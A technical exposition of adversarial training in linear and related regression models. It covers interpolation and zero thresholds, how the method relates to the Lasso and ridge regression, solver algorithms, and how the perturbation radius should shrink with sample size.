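The proof uses subgradients, which extend the idea of a slope to functions with kinks. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. At a kink there are many such planes.

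1. The objective is convex, so β̂ minimises it exactly when zero is one of its subgradients at β̂.
2. At an exact fit every residual is zero, and each |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| has a kink. Its subgradients are ρᵢxᵢ, for any ρᵢ between −1 and 1.
3. Because α̂ solves the dual problem, Xᵀα̂ is a subgradient of ‖β‖∗ at β̂.
4. Putting these together, the objective has subgradients of the form 2δ‖β̂‖∗(Xᵀρ/n + δXᵀα̂).
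5. This expression is zero only when ρ = −nδα̂, since X has full row rank. No entry of ρ may exceed 1 in size, so the choice is available only when nδ‖α̂‖∞ ≤ 1.

If the dual problem has several solutions, the relevant one is that whose largest entry is smallest.

The formula contains n because the norm appears in all n brackets of the objective, while each residual appears in only one. If the fit misses response i by a small amount h, one bracket increases by h, but the norm can fall by up to |α̂ᵢ|h, which reduces every bracket by up to δ|α̂ᵢ|h. The exact fit remains optimal as long as nδ|α̂ᵢ| ≤ 1 for every observation, so the largest |α̂ᵢ| determines the threshold.

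An analyst can bound δ̄ without solving the dual problem. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, nδ̄ lies between σₙ/√p and √p·σ₁, where σ₁ and σₙ are the largest and smallest singular values of X (the most and the least that X can stretch a vector in the space its rows span). In the example, these bounds only place δ̄ between 0.29 and 0.87. δ̄ is also at most the average absolute response divided by ‖β̂‖∗, where β̂ is the interpolator. In the example, this bound is 1.5/3 = 0.5, which happens to equal δ̄.

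In 2022, Ribeiro and colleagues stated that interpolation is optimal whenever δ is smaller than the smallest absolute value among the nonzero entries of X. This condition is not sufficient. In the example, that value is 1, but at δ = 0.6 the exact fit has an objective of 3.24, and even the zero vector has a lower one, 2.5. The 2023 theorem replaces the condition with the exact threshold.

Adding inputs tends to raise δ̄, because a model with more inputs can fit the same responses with smaller coefficients. In the 2023 simulations with n fixed at 60, δ̄ rose with the number of inputs. For random Fourier features, a set of randomly generated nonlinear inputs, δ̄ fell more slowly than the typical size of the inputs, so it rose relative to input size. Interpolation is therefore realistic when the data have many more inputs than observations. An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the responses,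 which may or may not undo the protection against attack.

The coefficients do not always jump at δ̄. They jump in the example because both observations have the same dual variable and lose their exact fit together. Suppose the second observation has inputs (0, 2, 0) instead. The exact fit becomes (2, 0.5, 0), the dual variables become 1 and 0.5, and the threshold is still 0.5. Only the first observation now loses its exact fit at the threshold, and b₁ changes smoothly, falling from 2 to 1.95 at δ = 0.51. In the original example it has dropped to 0.94 at that radius. In both cases the model fits the data exactly over a range of positive radii.

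### The zero threshold

At the other end of the path, Ribeiro and colleagues show that β = 0 is optimal if and only if

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁,

where the numerator again uses the attacker's norm. In the example Xᵀy = (2, 1, 0). Its largest entry is 2 and the responses add up to 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

The formula follows from comparing the changes in error and penalty when the coefficient vector moves from 0 to a small β. The average squared error falls by about 2(Xᵀy)ᵀβ/n. The penalty rises by about 2δ‖β‖∗‖y‖₁/n, because the residuals at β = 0 are the responses themselves. The largest reduction in error per unit of ‖β‖∗, over all directions, is 2‖Xᵀy‖/n. Once δ‖y‖₁ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖, moving away from 0 in any direction does not lower the sum of error and penalty.

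This result holds whether or not there are more inputs than observations. It also explains why the best slope fell to zero at a radius of 0.886 in the regression of Y on X with unlimited data. In that regression, the average of XY is 1 and the average of |Y| is 1.128, so the radius is 1/1.128 = 0.886.

Both thresholds depend on the norm. With an ℓ2 radius, the example has an interpolation threshold of 0.559 and a zero threshold of 0.745. The thresholds also depend on the units of the inputs, and doubling every input doubles both. An analyst who mixes centimetres and kilograms should therefore standardise the inputs first, or the same δ may be a large perturbation relative to the scale of one input and a small one relative to another. Doubling every response doubles the coefficients but leaves both thresholds unchanged, which is one reason an analyst can choose δ without knowing the noise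 level.

### How the path differs from the Lasso and ridge regression

The Lasso minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, and ridge regression replaces this penalty with λ‖β‖₂². On the two-observation dataset, the Lasso solution is (2 − λ, 1 − λ, 0) for λ up to 1, and the ridge solution is (2, 1, 0)/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.01, these solutions are (1.99, 0.99, 0) and about (1.96, 0.98, 0). Neither method fits the data exactly at any positive λ, though both approach the exact fit as λ goes to zero.

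In the Lasso and ridge regression, a residual of size h adds h² to the objective, while the accompanying reduction in the coefficients lowers it by an amount proportional to h. The reduction is larger when h is small, so a slight departure from the exact fit always lowers the objective. The adversarial objective also contains the product of the coefficient norm and the average absolute residual, so a small residual raises it by an amount proportional to h. When the radius is below δ̄, this increase exceeds the reduction from the smaller coefficients.

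Ribeiro and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated data with 60 observations and 200 independent Gaussian inputs. As the penalty weakened, the training error of the Lasso and ridge regression fell gradually. Under adversarial training with either norm, it dropped abruptly to zero at the radius the theorem predicts. They had seen the same pattern the year before on wheat genetics data, with 252 plant lines for training and 16,000 genetic markers as inputs.

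Away from interpolation, the methods can coincide. If the average absolute residual were constant, the penalty in the adversarial objective would depend only on the size of the coefficients. That happens when every residual is positive and every input has mean zero in the training data. The fitted values then average to zero, so the average absolute residual equals the average response ȳ, whatever β is. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

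mean squared error + (δ‖β‖∗ + ȳ)².

The minimiser of the adversarial training objective is also a Lasso solution for some λ under ℓ∞ perturbations, and a ridge solution under ℓ2 perturbations. This holds if the responses are positive, the inputs are centred and the coefficient norm is no larger than the smallest yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖, because then no fitted value can exceed its response.

Matching the slopes of the penalties gives the equivalent λ, although the formulas contain the fitted coefficients and so do not allow an analyst to convert δ to λ in advance:

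- For the Lasso, λ = 2δ(ȳ + δ‖β̂‖₁).
- For ridge regression, λ = δ² + δȳ/‖β̂‖₂.

As the coefficients approach zero, the equivalent ridge penalty grows without limit. Ridge regression with a finite λ never shrinks all its coefficients to zero unless Xᵀy is zero, while adversarial training does so at a finite δ.

A more general version of the result allows residuals with mixed signs. It requires every residual to be nonzero and the signs s = (s₁, …, sₙ) to satisfy Xᵀs = 0. That equation makes the rows of X linearly dependent, so it cannot hold on data that meet the full-row-rank condition of the interpolation theorem.

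When the condition fails, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that it still holds approximately in large samples if the inputs have mean zero and a symmetric distribution. Their argument treats the sign of each residual as unrelated to the inputs. This becomes less accurate as the coefficients shrink, so the approximation is safest for mild regularisation. In the regression of Y on X at δ = 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.517 instead of 1, so the residual tends to be positive when X is, and the average of sᵢxᵢ is about 0.35 rather than close to zero.

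The Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training can give very similar solutions on real data even where the exact conditions fail. Ribeiro and colleagues compared them on the Diabetes dataset, which records ten variables for 442 patients and the progression of their disease a year later. They traced every coefficient as the amount of regularisation changed. The paths for the two methods were almost indistinguishable when plotted against the ℓ1 norm of the solution, and both methods set some coefficients to exactly zero. The paths stayed close even where some fitted values exceeded the responses in absolute value.

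Ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training also gave similar paths, except under heavy regularisation. There the ridge coefficients decayed slowly, while the adversarial ones all dropped to zero at a δ of about 0.32, as the zero threshold predicts. The dataset has far more patients than variables, so it tests only the shrinking part of the path, not interpolation.

### Perturbing rows or columns

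The difference from the Lasso becomes clearer in robust regression, which assumes that the table of inputs contains an error Δ and minimises the largest possible length of the residual vector,

max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂.

The result depends on how the analyst limits Δ. Limiting each row, which holds one observation, gives adversarial training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, instead limited each column, which holds one input's values across all observations. With an ℓ2 limit of c on every column, they obtain

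‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁.

By the triangle inequality, an error in column j can lengthen the residual vector by at most c|βⱼ|, so the expression above is an upper bound. An adversary can reach this bound by making the error in each column parallel to the residual vector, with the sign that lengthens it, so that the effects of the errors add up.

This objective is the square-root Lasso, which is usually written as the square root of the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, with λ = c/√n. Varying λ gives the same set of solutions as the Lasso, but the same value of λ generally gives different solutions in the two problems. Xu and colleagues had in mind inputs produced by a noisy processing step, where the analyst knows roughly the size of the error in each input.

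With 100 observations and λ = 0.1, the column limit is c = 1. An adversary could change one input by 0.1 in every observation, or by 1 in only one observation. Adversarial training at δ = 0.1 under ℓ∞ perturbations allows the first change but not the second. At equal values of λ and δ, the square-root Lasso therefore guards against a larger set of errors.

The two methods nevertheless behave alike at both ends of the path. Stefansson and colleagues show that they belong to a family of estimators that all interpolate at small radii and return zero at large ones. On the two-observation dataset, the square-root Lasso also keeps the exact fit up to λ = 0.5 and then jumps to (1, 0, 0). At λ = 0.6 its first coefficient is 0.396, compared with 0.385 for adversarial training, and it reaches zero at 0.632 instead of 0.667. Near an exact fit, taking the square root of the squared error has the same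 effect as the adversarial product term, because both make a small residual increase the loss in proportion to its size.

A single limit on the whole table, as in El Ghaoui and Lebret, gives an ℓ2 penalty instead, and the solutions are generally not sparse. Xu and colleagues wrote that no earlier robust formulation, including those with separate limits on rows, produced sparse solutions. The Diabetes paths show that row limits do produce them if the error in each row is limited in ℓ∞ norm. In each case the sparsity comes from an ℓ1 penalty. Xu and colleagues explain the sparsity by saying that an input keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it remains relevant under every permitted error.

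The loss function also affects whether robust regression is exactly a penalised regression. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that, with row limits, it is if the analyst minimises the sum of absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual. Each observation's absolute residual grows by δ‖β‖∗, and under these losses that amount becomes a separate penalty term. Squaring also produces a term that multiplies the residual by δ‖β‖∗, so adversarial training with squared error matches the Lasso only under extra conditions.

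### Computing the solution

General-purpose convex optimisation software can minimise the closed form, but it becomes slow when there are many inputs. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, reduce the problem to a series of weighted ridge regressions. Their method rests on an identity for positive numbers a and b:

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η).

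The minimum occurs at η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, for instance, η = 0.75 gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16. For a fixed η, the square of a sum becomes a sum of squares, which is much easier to minimise.

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, each observation's loss is the square of a sum with p + 1 terms, namely |eᵢ| and δ|βⱼ| for every input j, where eᵢ is the residual. Write Tᵢ = |eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁ for the total. The algorithm then runs as follows:

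1. Set all weights wᵢ and γⱼ to 1.
2. Find the β that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + Σⱼ γⱼβⱼ².
3. Compute the residuals and totals at this β, and set wᵢ = Tᵢ/|eᵢ| and γⱼ = δ(ΣᵢTᵢ)/|βⱼ|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β stops changing.

An observation that the model already fits closely gets a large weight and tends to stay closely fitted. A coefficient near zero gets a large penalty and tends towards zero. A sequence of ridge regressions can therefore produce both interpolation and sparsity, which a single ridge regression cannot. On the two-observation dataset with δ = 0.6, the first three rounds give (b₁, b₂) = (1, 0.5), (0.98, 0.41) and (0.95, 0.34), and later rounds approach (0.385, 0). An exact fit or a zero coefficient would cause division by zero in the weights, so the software adds a tiny constant to prevent this.

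Most of the computing time goes into step 2. Solving it directly takes on the order of p²n + p³ operations, but an equivalent formula takes n²p + n³. With n = 500 observations and p = 50,000 inputs, the second formula needs about a ten-thousandth of the work. If both n and p are large, the conjugate gradient method can approximate the solution with less computation. An approximation is enough because the weights change in the next round. On genetic data from 504 wheat lines, Ribeiro and colleagues report that their solver converged in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a standard convex optimisation package, had not converged after a day.

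Classification needs a different method because the logistic loss is not a square. The loss contains δ‖β‖∗, which has kinks that slow down gradient methods. The method replaces this term with a new variable that must be at least δ‖β‖∗, which makes the loss smooth. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies this constraint. After k steps the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/k, or 1/k² with an accelerated version, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original loss. The repeated search for perturbations used in neural networks would bring no benefit, since a single signed gradient step already finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear model.

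The reweighting method extends beyond linear models. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* applies the same identity with only two terms per observation, the absolute residual and δ times the norm of the fitted function, so each round is a weighted kernel ridge regression.

Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, use the linear solver as one step in a sparse version of principal component analysis. The standard version summarises many variables with a few combinations of them, and normally gives every variable some weight in each combination. Letting an adversary perturb the combinations makes the weights sparse. For each component, finding the weights becomes an ℓ∞ adversarial regression with the component's scores in place of y, so both thresholds still apply. The method needs a δ below the zero threshold,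 because at or above it all the weights are zero. By default they set δ to that threshold times √(log(p)/n), for p variables and n observations, instead of searching for the best value. They use the perturbations only to obtain sparse weights and do not claim any protection against corrupted data.

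## The radius as regularisation: how fast it should shrink with sample size

The coefficient paths show how the fit to one dataset changes with δ. To use δ as a regularisation parameter, an analyst also needs to know which value brings the fit closest to β*, the coefficients that generated the data. The best δ falls as the sample grows, because noise then distorts the fit less. Xie and Huo write δ = η/n^γ, where n is the sample size and η and γ are positive constants, and derive the distribution of the estimate for each γ. With η = 1 and 10,000 observations, δ is 0.046 for γ = 1/3, 0.01 for γ = 1/2 and 0.0001 for γ = 1.

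### The gradient-norm expansion

The analysis starts from an approximation that holds when δ is small. Let h(z) be the loss as a function of the input z, with the parameters and the response held fixed. For any perturbation Δ of size at most δ, the mean value theorem gives

h(z + Δ) − h(z) = ∇h(ξ)ᵀΔ,

where ξ is a point between z and z + Δ. The rest of the derivation takes three steps.

1. Write ∇h(ξ) as ∇h(z) plus a difference. By the definition of the dual norm, the first part raises the loss by at most δ‖∇h(z)‖∗, and the second by at most δ‖∇h(ξ) − ∇h(z)‖∗.
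2. If the gradient is uniformly continuous, the difference becomes negligible for every z at once as δ shrinks. The second part then vanishes faster than δ.
3. The attacker can choose the perturbation that attains the dual norm of ∇h(z). This raises the loss by δ‖∇h(z)‖∗, give or take an equally negligible error.

Averaging over the data gives

average worst-case loss = average loss + δ × average ‖∇h‖∗ + o(δ),

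where o(δ) stands for terms that vanish faster than δ.

In a generalised linear model, such as linear, logistic or Poisson regression, the loss L depends on the inputs x only through f = xᵀβ. Its gradient in x is therefore L′β, where L′ is the derivative of L with respect to f. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the penalty becomes δ‖β‖₁ times the average of |L′|. For squared error, this penalty is the middle term of the closed form, and the remainder is exactly δ²‖β‖₁².

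Earlier work on neural networks used the same approximation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived the dual-norm penalty for general models from a first-order Taylor expansion. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) showed that training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduces the penalty's weight from δ to δ/2.

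### Three rates of shrinkage

Sampling error in the coefficients is typically of size 1/√n, so it helps to write β = β* + u/√n and look for the u that minimises the objective. After multiplication by n, the ordinary loss contributes −Gᵀu + ½uᵀHu. Here G is a normal random vector that represents the sampling noise, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. The penalty changes by an amount proportional to δ/√n, which becomes √n·δ after the same multiplication. The limit therefore depends on what happens to √n·δ = ηn^(1/2 − γ):

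- If γ is above 1/2, this factor goes to zero. The estimate has the same limiting distribution as the one from ordinary training, and the hedge disappears from it.
- If γ equals 1/2, the factor stays at η. The estimate still approaches β* at the rate 1/√n, but with a bias.
- If γ is below 1/2, the factor grows without limit and the penalty swamps the sampling noise. The error then shrinks only at the rate 1/n^γ, and n^γ times the error converges to a constant vector.

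At γ = 1/2 under ℓ∞ perturbations, the limit of √n(β̂ − β*) is the u that minimises

−Gᵀu + ½uᵀHu + η‖β*‖₁Kᵀu + ηr·(Σ sign(βⱼ*)uⱼ + Σ |uⱼ|).

The first sum runs over the nonzero coefficients and the second over those that are truly zero. The constant r is the expected value of |L′| at β*, and K is the gradient of that expected value with respect to β. In logistic regression, larger coefficients make the loss flatter on average, so K offsets part of the pull towards zero.

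Each |uⱼ| in the second sum has a kink at zero, and the minimiser can be exactly there, so the estimate of a truly zero coefficient is exactly zero with positive probability. The ℓ2 norm has no kink at a nonzero β*, so ℓ2 perturbations produce a bias but no exact zeros. Xie and Huo show that the same holds for every ℓp norm with p between 1 and ∞. Their theorem assumes that the number of inputs stays fixed as n grows and that β* is nonzero.

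### Linear regression with independent inputs

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. With half the squared error as the loss, |L′| is the absolute residual, so r = √(2/π)·σ ≈ 0.798σ. H is the identity matrix, K is zero, and the entries of G are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. The problem then splits into separate problems, one for each coefficient.

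For a nonzero coefficient, the solution is uⱼ = Gⱼ − 0.798ησ·sign(βⱼ*). Adversarial training therefore pulls each nonzero coefficient towards zero by 0.798ησ/√n, compared with a standard error of σ/√n. For a truly zero coefficient, the function to minimise is −Gⱼuⱼ + ½uⱼ² + 0.798ησ|uⱼ|. Its minimum is at exactly zero whenever |Gⱼ| ≤ 0.798ησ, which happens with probability

2Φ(0.798η) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 57.5% at η = 1 and 88.9% at η = 2. The noise level σ cancels, because it scales both the random part and the threshold. In logistic regression with small coefficients, the same argument gives about 68% at η = 1.

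| γ | Pull on a nonzero coefficient | Limiting probability that a truly zero coefficient is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Negligible next to the standard error | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.798ησ/√n | 2Φ(0.798η) − 1 |
| Below 1/2 | 0.798ησ/n^γ, which dominates the standard error | 1 |

The last entry in the table conflicts with Xie and Huo, who state that only γ = 1/2 recovers zeros and that plain adversarial training never reliably identifies the full set of nonzero coefficients. With independent inputs and γ below 1/2, the threshold for keeping a coefficient shrinks like 1/n^γ while the noise shrinks faster, like 1/√n, so the noise eventually stops pushing any zero coefficient over the threshold. But a smaller γ also increases the bias. With σ = 1, η = 1 and n = 10,000, γ = 1/3 pulls each nonzero coefficient down by 0.037, nearly four standard errors, whereas γ = 1/2 pulls it down by 0.008.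 Setting γ = 1/2 therefore gives the fastest shrinkage that still produces exact zeros.

Whether it also improves accuracy depends on how many coefficients are zero. At η = 1, the pull raises the limiting mean squared error of a nonzero coefficient from σ²/n to 1.64σ²/n and lowers that of a zero coefficient to 0.23σ²/n. The total error falls if fewer than about 55% of the coefficients are nonzero, or fewer than about 27% at η = 2.

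Under ℓ2 perturbations there are no zeros to gain from, and the best δ shrinks much faster. A pull of length a = 0.798σδ along the estimated coefficient vector adds a² to the total squared error. It also removes about 2a(p − 1)σ²/(n‖β*‖₂), because the estimated vector tends to be too long. The best radius is therefore close to

δ = (p − 1)σ/(0.798·n·‖β*‖₂),

which corresponds to γ = 1. A radius of order 1/√n would make the added bias outweigh the gain once n is large and p stays fixed.

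### Adaptive adversarial training

Plain adversarial training pulls all coefficients towards zero equally hard, which biases the large ones. Xie and Huo propose a two-step alternative that pulls mainly on the small ones:

1. Fit the model by ordinary training, which gives a preliminary estimate β̂.
2. Run adversarial training again, but let the attacker move input j by up to δ/|β̂ⱼ|.

The penalty changes from δ‖β‖₁ to δ·Σ|βⱼ|/|β̂ⱼ|, again multiplied by the average |L′|. The adaptive Lasso uses the same weights in its penalty.

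For an input with a nonzero coefficient, the preliminary estimate approaches βⱼ*, so the pull is of order n^(−γ), which is negligible next to the standard error if γ is above 1/2. For an irrelevant input, the preliminary estimate is of order 1/√n, and dividing by it raises the pull to order n^(1/2 − γ), which exceeds the sampling noise if γ is below 1. With γ between 1/2 and 1, the method therefore identifies exactly the right set of nonzero coefficients with probability approaching one (variable-selection consistency), and its estimates of those coefficients have no asymptotic bias.

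With n = 10,000, σ = 1, η = 1 and γ = 2/3, δ is 0.0022. In the linear example, this reduces a coefficient of 1 by only 0.0017, a sixth of a standard error. The second step sets a coefficient to zero if its preliminary estimate is smaller than √(0.798σδ), or about 0.041. An irrelevant input would be kept only if its estimate were more than four standard errors from zero, but a true coefficient of 0.03 would usually be set to zero as well. The consistency result covers coefficients that stay fixed while n grows, so it doesn't guarantee that weak effects are kept at a given sample size.

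When selection succeeds, the limiting variances of the coefficients add up to sσ², compared with dσ² for least squares, where s of the d coefficients are nonzero. With three relevant inputs out of ten, this is a 70% reduction. But the radius no longer describes a plausible attacker, because it allows the largest perturbations to the irrelevant inputs.

### Evidence from simulated and real data

Xie and Huo tested these predictions on simulated data with ten independent standard normal inputs. In the linear problem, three coefficients were nonzero (1, 0.8 and −0.4) and the noise variance was 0.01. In the logistic problem, two coefficients were nonzero (0.3 and 0.1). They set η = 1 throughout and measured the ℓ2 distance between the estimate and β*. Some of their results follow.

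| Method | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 400 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 4,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.460 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| γ = 1/2 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| γ = 1 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.138 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, γ = 2/3 | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

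They conclude that γ = 1/2 generally performs best among the plain versions. In linear regression, however, γ = 1 had a lower estimation error than γ = 1/2 at all six sample sizes. The logistic regression results support their conclusion better, since γ = 1/2 beat γ = 1 at every size. However, γ = 1/3 was better still at 1,000 and 2,000 observations, where weak coefficients and few data favour heavy shrinkage.

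The linear results are hard to reconcile with the theory. For three nonzero coefficients out of ten, the limit formulas give a total squared error of about 6.5σ²/n at γ = 1/2 and 10σ²/n at γ = 1, which is the opposite of the reported ranking. The errors are also too large for the stated noise. The least-squares estimate from 100 observations should differ from β* by about 0.033, and training at γ = 1 should have a similar error, but the reported error is 0.090. Each sample size uses the first n observations of a single dataset, and the tables have no error bars, so they are weak evidence for any ranking of the radii.

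Holding η at 1 also makes the comparison at n = 1,000 a poor test of the rate. At that sample size, the three values of γ are just three radii, 0.1, 0.032 and 0.001, and a different η would reorder them. A test of the rate has to track how the error falls as n grows, and that evidence is clearer. In the logistic problem, the error at γ = 1/3 barely improved between 4,000 and 10,000 observations, while at γ = 1/2 it fell by half.

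No plain version was consistently best on real data either. On California house prices, γ = 1 predicted better than γ = 1/2 at every training size from 300 upwards. On a dataset for recognising pulsars from radio signals, γ = 1/3 was the best plain version at every size. The adaptive version usually had the lowest error on both datasets, but with only 100 houses its squared error was 0.638, compared with 0.355 to 0.380 for the plain versions. The first step supplies the weights for the second, so a poor first fit can make the second fit worse.

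### More inputs than observations

The limit theorem keeps the number of inputs fixed, which rules out problems such as genetics, where inputs outnumber observations. In 2024, Xie and Huo, in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved a bound for this case that holds at finite sample sizes. They assume that only s of the p coefficients are nonzero and that each input has an average square of at most 1. With ℓ∞ perturbations and

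δ = 5.73·√(log p/n),

the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true values of Xβ is, with high probability, at most a constant times s·log(p)/n. The constant depends on the noise and on ‖β*‖₂. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over such sparse problems, so adversarial training is nearly minimax optimal. The Lasso has the same guarantee.

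The result needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. Let v be the difference between two candidate coefficient vectors, and suppose it is concentrated on a few inputs, meaning that its absolute entries outside some set of s inputs add up to at most three times those inside. The condition requires ‖Xv‖₂/√n to be at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖v‖₂ for every such v. Sparse coefficient vectors that differ noticeably must then make noticeably different predictions. The condition fails if two inputs are identical, because the data cannot show which one matters.

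Ribeiro and colleagues had proved a bound in 2023 that needs neither sparsity nor this condition, but it shrinks only as 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, that bound is 10 times smaller and the sparse one is 100 times smaller.

The constant 5.73 is too large for many practical samples. If the responses are roughly normal, the zero threshold ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁ cannot exceed about 1.25 for inputs on this scale. With 500 inputs, the recommended radius exceeds 1.25 when n is below about 130, so adversarial training would return the zero vector. Xie and Huo used a constant of 1 in their experiments, so they tested the rate but not the recommended radius. With 500 inputs, of which eight mattered, the prediction error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as n rose from 50 to 400. At n = 400, the estimates of the eight coefficients were still 0.02 to 0.04 too close to zero.

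Some inputs matter together, such as genes in one pathway or the indicator variables for a single category. For these, Xie and Huo let the attacker move all the groups of inputs at once, each within an ℓ2 ball. The penalty then adds up the ℓ2 norms of the groups' coefficients, as in the group Lasso, and tends to keep or drop a group as a whole. If the nonzero coefficients lie in g of the L groups, and those g groups contain m inputs in total, the rate becomes (m + g·log L)/n. In the simulation, the eight relevant inputs filled two of 125 groups of four. This lowers the numerator from 49.7 to 17.7, and the group version predicted better.

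### Why δ need not depend on the noise level

Both high-dimensional bounds require δ to exceed a multiple of

‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁,

where ε is the vector of noise terms. Xie and Huo use a multiple of 2, and Ribeiro and colleagues use 3. The ratio is the zero threshold for a dataset whose responses consist only of noise. A radius above it is large enough that adversarial training would find nothing in pure noise.

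Rescaling the noise changes neither this ratio nor any zero threshold. For normal noise, the numerator is at most about 2σ√(n·log p) and the denominator is close to 0.798σn, so σ cancels and the radius is of order √(log p/n). The Lasso condition, λ ≥ 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, has no denominator that cancels σ. An analyst therefore has to estimate σ or choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The square-root Lasso avoids this because σ cancels there too, as in adversarial training.

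The adversarial penalty adjusts to the noise because it contains the average absolute residual. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* gives a formula for the ridge penalty that ℓ2-adversarial training applies at each moment of gradient-based fitting:

λ = (δ² + 0.798δs/‖β‖₂)/(1 + 0.798δ‖β‖₂/s).

Here s is the current root mean squared error, not the number of nonzero coefficients. With δ fixed at 0.1 and ‖β‖₂ = 1, the penalty falls as the fit improves, from 0.083 at an error of 1 to 0.010 at an error of 0.1.

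To apply the condition in practice, Ribeiro and colleagues draw a vector ξ of standard normal values, compute ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁ and set δ proportional to the result. For 1,000 observations of 1,000 independent standard normal inputs, the ratio is typically about 0.135. With a multiple of 2, the condition requires a δ of at least 0.27, while the general formula gives 0.48. The simulated ratio is smaller when the inputs are strongly correlated, because the noise can then align by chance with fewer distinct directions. On the wheat genetics data, adversarial training with a radius set this way predicted about as well as a Lasso tuned by full cross-validation.

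For large n, this radius lies above the interpolation threshold δ̄. If it were below, the bound would apply to a model that fits every response exactly, whose error at the training inputs equals the average squared noise. Unlike the bound, that error does not shrink as n grows. A radius chosen for statistical accuracy therefore eventually stops the model from fitting the noise. The guarantee is still limited, because Xie and Huo's bound contains a term in ‖β*‖₂² that remains even without noise.

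### Extension to kernels

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* extends the method of choosing the radius without knowing the noise level to flexible functions. Here the attacker perturbs the transformed features. For standard kernels scaled so that every feature vector has length 1, setting δ proportional to 1/√n gives an average squared error of order σR/√n, where R is the norm of the true function, which grows with the function's size and roughness.

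Kernel ridge regression achieves the same rate if its penalty is proportional to (σ/R)/√n, but setting that penalty requires knowing the ratio of noise to signal. With a penalty proportional to 1/√n alone, the bound becomes (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times larger when σ = 0.1 and R = 1. In tests on several regression datasets, adversarial training with the default radius matched or outperformed kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. Both methods used cross-validation to choose the kernel's width.

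A radius of order 1/√n is not always best. For a linear kernel with p inputs, the error bound is of order σ²p/n if δ is below (σ/R)·p/n. This agrees with the earlier calculation for ℓ2 perturbations, where the best δ was of order 1/n. The larger 1/√n radius gives a guarantee that does not depend on the number of inputs, which matters when p is comparable to n or larger.

### Extension to precision matrices

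A precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix. For normal variables, a zero entry means that two variables are independent once the others are known, so the pattern of zeros describes a network of direct links. Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, estimates the matrix C by minimising

−log det C + average of max{ (x + Δ)ᵀC(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ }.

Without the perturbation, this is the usual maximum likelihood problem. The same three regimes appear: the estimator has no asymptotic bias when γ > 1/2, has a bias of order 1/√n when γ = 1/2, and converges at the slower rate n^γ when γ < 1/2.

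Under ℓ∞ perturbations, no efficient method is known for the exact inner maximisation, so Xie minimises an upper bound. The bound adds a penalty of 2δ·Σ ωₖ|Cₖⱼ| plus δ² times the sum of all |Cₖⱼ|, where ωₖ is the average absolute value of variable k. These weights adjust the penalty to each variable's scale. For d variables and δ of order √(log d/n), the method finds the correct pattern of zeros with high probability if the real links are strong enough and absent links do not resemble combinations of real ones too closely.

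Xie compared the method with a uniform ℓ1 penalty in simulations with 30 variables, five of them on a scale ten times larger than the rest. On one network with 20 observations, the method classified 87.6% of possible links correctly. The uniform penalty classified 23.3% correctly on the raw data and 86.9% on standardised data, so standardising removes most of the method's advantage in accuracy. Only 13% of the possible links existed, so an empty network would also have scored 86.9%. The method found 9.5% of the real links, compared with 0.6% for the uniform penalty on standardised data.

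Xie also proves that the ℓ2 version equals an existing estimator that guards against all normal distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the fitted one. *Optimal Uncertainty Size in Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (2019) had already shown that the radius that minimises this estimator's error is of order 1/n, whereas the estimator's designers had argued for order 1/√n. The optimal radius for linear regression under ℓ2 perturbations is also of order 1/n. The case for 1/√n is therefore strongest where the analyst wants exact zeros or has many inputs, and weaker where the only aim is to estimate a few parameters accurately. This case also differs from the argument for a radius large enough to cover the true distribution, which is how Stefansson and colleagues interpret δ.

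### Vanishing protection against a fixed attacker

A radius that shrinks with sample size gives little protection in large samples against an attacker whose perturbation limit stays fixed. As δ goes to zero, the fitted coefficients approach β*, and their error under attack approaches that of an undefended model. In the regression of Y on X, training at δ = 1/√n with 10,000 observations gives a slope of about 0.992. Against an attacker with r = 0.5, this slope has an expected squared error of 2.038, compared with 2.048 for a slope of 1 and 1.758 for the best slope, so it achieves less than 4% of the possible reduction in error.

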